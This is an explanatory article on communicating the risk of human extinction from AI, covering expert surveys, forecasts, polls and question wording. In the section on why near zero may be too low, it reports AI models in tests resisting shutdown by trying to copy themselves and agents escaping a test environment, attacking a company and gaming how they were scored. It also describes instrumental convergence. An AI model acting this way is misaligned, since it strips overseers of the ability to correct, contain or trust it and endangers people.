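# Communicating the risk of human extinction from AI to people who think it very unlikely

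## What is being communicated, and how far experts disagree about it

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans within a stated period, such as the next ten years or the years up to 2100. People who warn of it mean this literally. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaks of "the last human drawing the last breath" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Other researchers, including some leaders in the field, put the probability at practically zero. Most people outside the field have never needed a view, and many give an initial estimate near zero when asked.

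Discussions of extinction can easily shift to broader outcomes. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent and comparably severe loss of humanity's prospects or control, so it includes futures in which people survive but never again decide anything important. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could end in extinction, but it need not. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* describes a worry about enfeeblement, in which people gradually cede control to machines until they can no longer shape their own future, or even understand it. Most arguments about extinction concern superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, so a listener who is thinking of today's chatbots is judging a different claim.

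In the usual account of how AI could kill everyone, people lose control of it. Grace and Young (2024) set out the steps in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but will not work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. Because the systems will be highly competent, they will gain power and from then on control the future.

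The argument so far covers only loss of control. To reach extinction, it needs a further premise, which researchers call instrumental convergence. This is the idea that a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. People can switch machines off, and they use resources too, so killing them could help the system reach a goal that has nothing to do with them. The standard example is a superintelligence told to make as many paper clips as possible, which ends up turning all matter, including humans, into paper clips. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter system could trick somebody into making and releasing a deadly virus, and Soares suggested that it might do the work itself in an automated laboratory. Extinction could also happen without any loss of control, if a person who wanted mass death got an AI system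 to design the virus.

### The 2023 statement, and three aims

The best-known form of the claim is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023. Its signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to entire societies. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, list among them the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The center kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Its shortness also limits its use as evidence, because it gives no probability,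 date or mechanism, and someone who thinks the risk is 1% can sign it along with someone who thinks it is 90%.

A few days later, on 2 and 3 June, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 US adults about the statement and about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common estimate of that chance was around 1%, with a long tail of much higher ones. In their report on the poll, Jamie Elsey and David Moss told decision makers and communicators to expect that many of their listeners would start out thinking extinction from AI very unlikely, and this subject grew out of that advice. They did not call those listeners mistaken, and they thought the public was not obviously out of step with researchers who worry about the risk.

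The audience may be the general public, elected legislators, the staff who brief them, or officials in ministries and agencies. With any of these audiences, speakers can have quite different aims. For example, a senator's aide may think the chance of human extinction from AI is one in a thousand. A speaker who wants to convey an estimate succeeds if the aide can later report correctly what a group of experts answered, and to what question, even if the aide disagrees with them. A speaker who wants to change the aide's own estimate succeeds only if that estimate changes. A speaker who wants support for action does not need to change the estimate, since a one-in-a-thousand chance may be enough for the aide to recommend a law on safety testing.

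A speaker can achieve one of these aims without another. For example, a talk can raise every listener's estimate without winning support for any law. A speaker who wants to change listeners' estimates, rather than only convey one, also needs grounds for thinking the new estimate is better than the old. Experts disagree so widely that a low starting estimate (the probability a person gives before hearing the message) is not in itself an error.

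### What experts and forecasters estimate

The most familiar figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely progress in AI was to bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median (middle) answer of 5% and a mean (average) of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

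In the peer-reviewed version of the survey, Korzekwa and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Another question asked respondents to divide their probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, a median of 5% again but a mean of only 9%.

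AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the newer numbers in September 2026. On the main question, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three wordings of the question combined, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied. The survey team thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at the venues it drew names from. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they were published.

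Anyone who quotes the 10% should quote the question with it. The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as death, so a respondent's figure for extinction alone can be no higher, and the main wording sets no date. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is based on asking 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Models learn from text that people wrote, so their answers are hardly independent evidence, but a listener who asks a chatbot will probably get a similar number.

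Professional forecasters give much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) estimated a range of threats to humanity. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median specialist gave 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. It is hard to say which group to trust more, because the superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record on extinction. In the institute's newer panel, specialists predict AI progress in general, and those forecasts can be checked sooner. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in those forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. They add that the great majority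 of the forecasts predict far less progress than the heads of AI companies do when they speak of imminent superintelligence.

Individual experts' estimates range from effectively zero, the view of the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to the 99% given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). More estimates appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but they answer different questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the estimate of Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives Hinton's. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Geoffrey Irving's and Marcus Williams's. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva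 existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Neel Nanda's, from a series of video interviews with current and former staff of the big laboratories.

| Person | Estimate | Of what | Period and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | effectively zero | existential catastrophe | no period | Field |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans | potentially within a decade | NDTV |
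| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | extinction | no period | SMARTmania |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | extinction | next decade | Los Angeles Times |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no period | Hindustan Times |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | extinction | no period | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
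| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | existential catastrophe | no period | Field |

These people are not a representative sample of any group. The makers of the interview series acknowledge this about their own interviewees, because they approached people through personal contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

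Risk estimates also lose their time periods and definitions as people repeat them. Hubinger wrote about the next decade. In the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article, this became "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. "Catastrophe" can also mean something far short of extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed over three rounds gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is roughly one person in eight thousand, so a listener can learn very little about extinction risk from these estimates.

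### Why they disagree

Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, to find out why experts disagree so widely. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale, where 1 is strong disagreement, and their answers formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals or drives of their own, that we can always turn a misbehaving system off, and that warnings of catastrophe go too far. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control without anybody designing them to. Average agreement that we can always turn a misbehaving system off was 2.93 among academics and 1.29 among safety researchers.

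The camps overlap more than you would expect from their labels. Of all respondents, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth held both views.

Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. About 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well (the paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it). Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

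The data only weakly support that conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the work. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject. Field randomly assigned respondents a short text to read and asked for their views again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was small enough that it could be due to chance.

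### The case for a negligible risk

LeCun's near-zero figure is consistent with the tool view. If AI systems have only the aims people give them, and people keep the ability to switch them off, the argument from loss of control fails. One of Field's respondents said that today's language models have broad understanding but no motivations or objectives of their own. Others doubted that present methods lead to general intelligence, and 42% of the sample agreed that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to be worth worrying about.

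Another objection is that even a hostile and capable AI might not be able to kill everyone. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that wiping out the species would be harder than people imagine. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8.3 billion people would still leave 830,000 alive. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an attempt to make such a disease would probably fail, because the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right and one misplaced piece ruins the whole.

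Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the claim because she says scientific claims must be possible to disprove. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is hard to disprove, since it could still have been sound if humanity survives to 2036, and no one would be left to check it if humanity does not.

Some critics think the surveys are poor evidence for the risk, whatever its true size. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions came from a doomer's perspective, and some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam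 took part but regretted it, because the survey asked for speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the conferences on AI ethics. Several critics noted that the group had received money from organisations in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI extinction is common.

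Only some of these criticisms apply to the 5% median. The question that produced it refers to "future AI advances" and does not make respondents assume machines that surpass them at everything, so Dietterich's complaint about that assumption applies to other questions in the survey. Van Erven's complaint does apply to the median. Korzekwa and colleagues checked for bias in who chose to respond and found that most groups did so at similar rates. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations did not reveal the topic and that participants were paid. This addresses the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part, but not Dietterich's deeper point that most respondents were guessing and had not carefully analysed the risk. If he is right, the median is weak evidence for 5%, and equally weak evidence against a much higher or lower figure.

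### The case that near zero is too low

A person who puts the probability near zero must be almost certain that some step in the argument fails. People who think that certainty is unjustified can now point to AI systems' behaviour as well as theory. Hindustan Times reports that models in laboratory tests have learned to seek power and have taken steps to avoid shutdown, such as trying to copy themselves to another server. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania. Such episodes are evidence against the belief that AI systems do only what their makers intend. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require far more than breaking into a company's computers.

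Vermeer and Xing describe obstacles to extinction in the strict sense. If an AI system took permanent control, the result would be an existential catastrophe even if the last 830,000 people survived. Believers in the danger also reply that what is difficult for human biologists may not be difficult for a superintelligence. Khlaaf's objection applies most strongly to this reply, because if the imagined system can overcome any obstacle that anybody names, no fact about viruses or laboratories can lower the estimate of the risk.

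The remaining argument rests on who is worried. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers people who dismiss such scenarios as too improbable by pointing to the signatories of the 2023 statement, many of them independent of industry. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Such testimony gives an outsider fair reason to doubt that the risk is zero, but little help in choosing between 1% and 50%.

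When more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reports. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives a similar account from a researcher who read thousands of such answers and found the worries more immediate and more social than the extinction debate suggests. These findings are compatible with the 10% median, because a person can think a disaster has a one in ten chance of happening and still worry more, day to day, about other things. Among the AI Impacts respondents, for example, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that helps spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

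## Finding out what the audience believes before speaking

A speaker who does not know what listeners already think can easily give them the wrong talk. People who put the extinction risk at 20% do not need to be convinced that it is above zero, and people who put it at one in a million will not follow an argument that assumes it is 10%. Speakers usually rely on opinion polls instead of asking, but polls are easy to misread because pollsters have asked about different outcomes over different periods. Many pollsters also asked how concerned people are, which is different from how likely they think the event is.

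### One poll, three headlines

In a June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, respondents estimated the percentage chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, but the median was 15% and the mean 26%. The researchers estimate that 13% of US adults would say there is no chance.

A journalist could accurately report from this poll that Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction is 1%, that half of Americans put it at 15% or more, or that the average estimate is 26%. These figures differ so much because of the long tail of high answers. Suppose eleven people answer 0, 1, 1, 1, 3, 15, 20, 45, 50, 60 and 90%. Their mode is 1%, their median 15% and their mean 26%, just as in the poll. A talk written for people who put the chance at 26% would suit hardly anyone in this group, since five of them are at 3% or below and four are at 45% or above. Elsey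 and Moss, who ran the poll, thought the mean somewhat misleading for this reason and advised anyone reporting such estimates to show the whole distribution.

Their advice to expect listeners who think extinction very unlikely is sound but incomplete. It rests on the most common answers, which were near zero, but the people who gave them were not a majority. Half the public put the risk at 15% or more, three times the median answer of AI researchers in October 2023. Even then, "the public does not believe it" was a poor description of public opinion.

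The poll has the usual weaknesses of an online survey, which the researchers tried to reduce. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays users to take part in studies, and called the survey "A survey about current attitudes" so that it would not attract people with a special interest in AI. They then used multilevel regression and poststratification. They modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, used the model to predict the answer of each kind of person in the country, and weighted each prediction by that group's share of the adult population. This corrects for a sample with, say, too many graduates. It cannot correct for every other difference between Prolific users and the public, although a second weighting that accounted for how often people go online gave much the same results.

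A bigger doubt is whether the percentages accurately reflect what respondents believe. The researchers told respondents to expect a survey of about four minutes, and the estimate of extinction risk was one of several questions about AI, so they had little time to think about it. Elsey and Moss warned that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand what their figures imply, and that answers could depend heavily on the wording and the response options.

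### How the question shapes the answer

There was already some evidence for that warning. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities had asked 2,444 US adults a similar question but had them choose from answers in words. 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so for fifty years. In its June report, Rethink Priorities says 66% chose "not at all likely" in the earlier survey, probably in answer to the ten-year question. When people had to write a number in June, only 13% wrote zero.

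Opinion almost certainly didn't move that far in less than two months. The longer period in the June question explains some of the gap. The rest probably comes from people who would naturally say "not at all likely" but would write 1% or 5% if they had to pick a figure. A legislator's aide who calls extinction "very unlikely" could likewise mean one chance in twenty or one in a million, and a speaker can only find out by asking.

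People's estimates of extinction risk vary with the period they are asked about. In July 2018, 395 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause. Their median answer was 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for the next 100 and 20% for the next 500. At a constant yearly risk, 1% over 50 years would come to about 2% over 100 years and just under 10% over 500, so these people either expected the danger to grow or, more likely, did not calculate. In April 2023, pollsters found that 9% of people thought extinction from AI moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. When the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens that month without setting a time limit, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The period cannot explain the whole difference, because "somewhat likely" is also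 a lower bar than "moderately likely".

**Very small numbers.** Percentages are awkward for anyone whose estimate is far below 1%. The Mechanical Turk workers typed their figures into a blank box. For the 50-year question, 34% of them typed 0, 19% typed 1 and only 5% typed something in between. Many of those who typed 0 had probably rounded down. The researcher Spencer Greenberg had earlier given workers on the same site a list of eighteen options, six of them below 1%. The median answer was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in another, although each sample had more than 200 people and the wording was the same. A 2013 survey by Randle and Eckersley in four English-speaking countries had no option below 1 in 100, which it labelled "No chance, almost no chance".

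Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million cannot give that answer on Randle and Eckersley's scale, and has to type 0.0001 on a percentage scale. Asking for odds in the form "1 in ___" makes a million as easy to write as ten. The format matters most for people whose estimates are near zero. In an audience that reports 1%, some people may mean one in a hundred and others only "tiny", and an argument for action may work for only one of these groups.

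People may answer 50% because they think extinction is as likely as not, or because they have no idea and reason that "it will happen or it won't". A percentage question alone cannot distinguish the two. If some of the high answers in the June 2023 poll came from people who had no idea, the mean of 26% overstates how likely respondents thought extinction was.

Asking people how sure they are helps only a little, because people can feel certain of an opinion they formed a few seconds ago. The Mechanical Turk workers rated their confidence from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"). For the 50-year estimate, the median rating was 80 and the most common was 100. Yet 49 of the 395 workers remarked afterwards, unprompted, that they rarely or never think about the subject.

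**Naming a cause.** Before mentioning any particular danger, YouGov's April 2023 poll asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When the poll then named nine possible causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 46% about AI doing so. Nuclear weapons are only one way the human race could end, so general concern about extinction should be at least as common as concern about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov describes the discrepancy as a case of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than the general outcome that includes it.

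Experts' answers also seem to depend on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, but 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI systems, even though this narrower outcome cannot be more probable. Different researchers answered the two versions, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Mentioning loss of control may also have given respondents a mechanism to picture. A speaker who asks an audience about "extinction" before a talk and "extinction through loss of control" afterwards could get a higher figure without having changed anyone's mind.

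In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, and AI in 9%. A year earlier, when YouGov gave respondents a list of threats, 17% picked AI. That share was nearly twice as large even though people given the list seem to have picked only about two threats each, while those who wrote their own answers usually gave three.

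Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of the idea until somebody mentions it, or they may think of it but find it too silly to write down. The organisation had tried to measure this embarrassment in its April 2023 poll by asking respondents what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the mean 18%, while 9% of respondents held that view themselves. Some respondents may have attributed their own opinion to others to avoid admitting it, or they may have guessed too high, and the researchers could not tell which.

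Some changes to a questionnaire have little effect on the answers. YouGov's first poll on the subject, earlier in April 2023, drew complaints because the preceding questions mentioned machines overtaking human intelligence and "profound risks to society". In the second poll, YouGov didn't ask those questions beforehand, let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI alongside eight other threats. The share who were at least somewhat concerned was 46% both times. Asking the Mechanical Turk workers about humans being wiped out rather than going extinct also made no difference to their answers.

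### What people mean by "concerned"

Most polls since 2023 have asked about concern. Rethink Priorities pointed out early on that respondents could be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can truthfully say "very concerned", because the loss would be total.

People can think a cause of human extinction is likely without being concerned about it. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the two figures happened to be close, at 44% and 46%, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

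People who express concern in a survey also may not worry much from day to day. In June 2023, an estimated 68% of US adults would have said that they worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. In the April poll by Rethink Priorities, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely associated with worry than expecting extinction was. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to picture losing a job than the end of humanity.

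### The change by 2026

YouGov's question about concern has the longest record. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, the figures were 18% and 25%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 with nearly the same wording, in which 36% were very or somewhat concerned. Between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, concern about extinction did not grow and may have fallen.

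SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The most comparable earlier figure is the 44% from YouGov's April 2023 survey, which also set no time limit. The wording differed slightly, but this is the best available sign that people's estimates of the risk rose, as well as their concern. The rise came almost a year before the warnings of September 2026.

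Polls quickly followed Jacob Coxon's resignation that month. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary, which combines the three groups as people who think AI "could destroy humanity one day".

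In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that only 33% thought the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction when ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked in October.

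The public looks much more alarmed at 73% than at 33%, but most of that difference comes from the wording of the questions. "Could potentially threaten" is a very weak claim, and a person who puts the risk at 1% or even 0.1% can be somewhat concerned about it but would not call it high. Questions about a larger risk get fairly similar answers. In the Politico poll, 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty, which is close to the 33% in the ABC poll. About a third of Americans, then, seem to regard extinction from AI as a serious prospect.

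Comparing different polls can also overstate how much opinion has changed. Quinnipiac's 73% is far higher than YouGov's 46% from 2023, but the wording and the pollster both differ. Reuters and Ipsos had asked about the future of humankind in August 2025, and about the same share of voters gave the same answer then, despite the fourteen months of news that followed, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. People had noticed the latest warnings. In an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. One reading is that most people who would agree that AI "could" endanger humanity already did, and that the news made some of them more worried without persuading many others.

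None of these pollsters asked for a percentage, so the most common estimate could still be near 1%, as it was in June 2023, without contradicting any of the 2026 results. It could also have risen to 5% or 10%. YouGov's 44% and 53% make it likely that estimates have risen somewhat, but they don't show which estimate is now most common. A sizeable group remains unpersuaded, since 25% of Quinnipiac's respondents were not so concerned or not concerned at all, and 37% of Politico's did not choose any of the three answers from moderate risk upwards. Rethink Priorities' old advice still applies to this group, but it is a less reliable description of a whole audience than it was in 2023, when it was already incomplete.

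Many people who accept that AI could end humanity are mainly thinking about something else when they worry about AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 US citizens surveyed in August could each pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. AI came fifth with 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). In Chapman University's survey of American fears, conducted in spring 2026, AI reached the top ten for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) lists AI harming the political process third and AI hurting the economy seventh. The other AI fears it mentions concern the environment, work and personal relationships. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

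### Party, age and experience

In 2023 ideology made hardly any difference to concern about extinction. Since then concern has risen by 19 points among liberals and has not changed among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Other polls from 2026 also found more worry on the left, including YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll described in Shorouk News' *استطلاع*. Earlier in the year, YouGov had asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and found a smaller gap in the same direction.

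| When | What people said | Left | Right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | YouGov |
| August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 12% of Democrats | 18% of Republicans | YouGov |
| by March 2026 | concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | YouGov |
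| September 2026 | concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | YouGov |
| September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk | 43% (by 2024 vote) | 34% (by 2024 vote) | The Blaze |
| September 2026 | the risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | YouGov |
| October 2026 | high risk of human extinction | 40% of Democrats | 24% of Republicans | The Pulse of NH |
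| October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about three-quarters of Democrats | about half of Republicans | Shorouk News |

Only the two rows on concern that AI will end humanity repeat the same question, so they are the best evidence of change. The August 2025 row points the other way, but the three-choice limit may partly explain that. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for less obvious answers. Rethink Priorities suspected the same effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform named AI most often.

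Whether conservatives are more or less worried than others also depends on what people imagine AI doing. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll of registered voters in late February and early March 2026, in which 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The figure was 58% among Republicans and 63% among very conservative voters. Conservatives were thus more worried than average about loss of control, but polls on extinction months later showed them less worried than liberals.

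Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have limited concern among his supporters, but none of these pollsters tested that explanation. In the Politico poll, 17% of people on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The gap between the two sides came almost entirely from the next answer down, "significant risk", which 26% on the left and 17% on the right chose.

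Age has predicted concern more consistently. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Use of AI is a much less reliable predictor. In the same poll, 63% of frequent users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI tools, and in late 2024 people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned than the rest. But heavy users in the Chapman survey of 2026 worried less about AI. These findings may not conflict, because the Chapman survey asked about other harms and AI users in 2026 are a much larger and more ordinary group than in early 2023. They are still a poor basis for guessing what a room of software engineers will think.

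Clearer Thinking tried to predict Americans' overall concern about AI from a range of personal characteristics, using data that Travis M. dates to October 2025. The model explained only 8% of the variation, and political alignment had no statistically significant effect. Even with the partisan gap in 2026, nearly one in four Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and most Democrats did not. A speaker can therefore infer very little about a listener's estimate of the risk from their party alone.

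### Measuring one's own audience

Asking the audience directly takes four short questions. The order matters, because any mention of AI or extinction will influence the answers that follow.

1. **Salience.** "Which problems do you think most need attention over the next few years?" This comes first, with blank spaces and no list, and nothing before it should mention AI.
2. **Probability.** "What is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans before 2100?" People can answer as a percentage or as "1 in ___", and there is a separate box for "I don't know", so that nobody has to write 50% to say so. The question should spell out the outcome and the date, because some listeners will otherwise include a lasting loss of control, or think of the next thousand years.
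3. **Confidence.** "What are the lowest and highest figures you would think reasonable?" A range is likely to be more useful than a rating from 0 to 100, given how sure the Mechanical Turk workers said they were. Someone who answers 1%, with a range from 0 to 40%, is in a very different position from someone who answers 1% and will not go above 2%.
4. **Concern.** "In your daily life, how much do you worry about this?" It is best to keep the word "concerned" out of the question, since people can use it to mean a probability.

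The questionnaire should have a neutral title, as the Prolific survey did, or only people who already care about AI will fill it in. Answers should be anonymous, especially among colleagues, who may fear looking foolish whichever way they answer. If that fear seems a serious problem, the speaker can also ask what respondents think others in the room would say, although a gap between the two answers has more than one explanation. A questionnaire would be odd for a single official, but the speaker can ask in conversation what probability of extinction the official has in mind and over what period.

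For a small group, the clearest report lists every answer in order of size. For a larger one, the speaker can count the answers in bands, as long as the bands separate zero from very small numbers and do not group together everything below 10%. The speaker should also count the people who did not know or did not reply. A report on thirty staff might read: three wrote zero, six wrote a number above zero but below 0.1%, seven between 0.1% and 1%, four above 1% and up to 10%, and three above 10%; four did not know and three did not reply.

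## Stating a small probability so that it is understood

Suppose a speaker tells a senator's aide that the median superforecaster in a 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The aide may believe the figure without understanding it. People are bad at handling probabilities this small. Some round them down to zero, and others react to the disaster and hardly notice how unlikely it is. The same person can do either, depending on how the speaker states the probability.

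None of the experiments in this section concerned AI. The participants bought insurance against floods or losses of money, priced cancer risks in drinking water, compared chemical plants or chose between gambles. The researchers usually stated an exact probability, and the participants could often buy protection for themselves, neither of which is possible for extinction from AI. The results are good reasons to try one wording before another, but a speaker can't use them to predict how much difference the wording will make.

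### Why some people ignore a 1% risk and others overpay

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. When the chance of the loss was higher than 1%, the average bid was close to the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability). At 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents. This split persisted when the researchers raised the loss to $40 and let people play 50 rounds at 1%.

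The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. According to *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets* (2010), consumers tend to be either barely interested in catastrophe insurance or strangely enthusiastic about it. Professionals also dismiss small risks. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) recounts that before the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, firms in the industry thought such an accident so unlikely that they gave it no attention.

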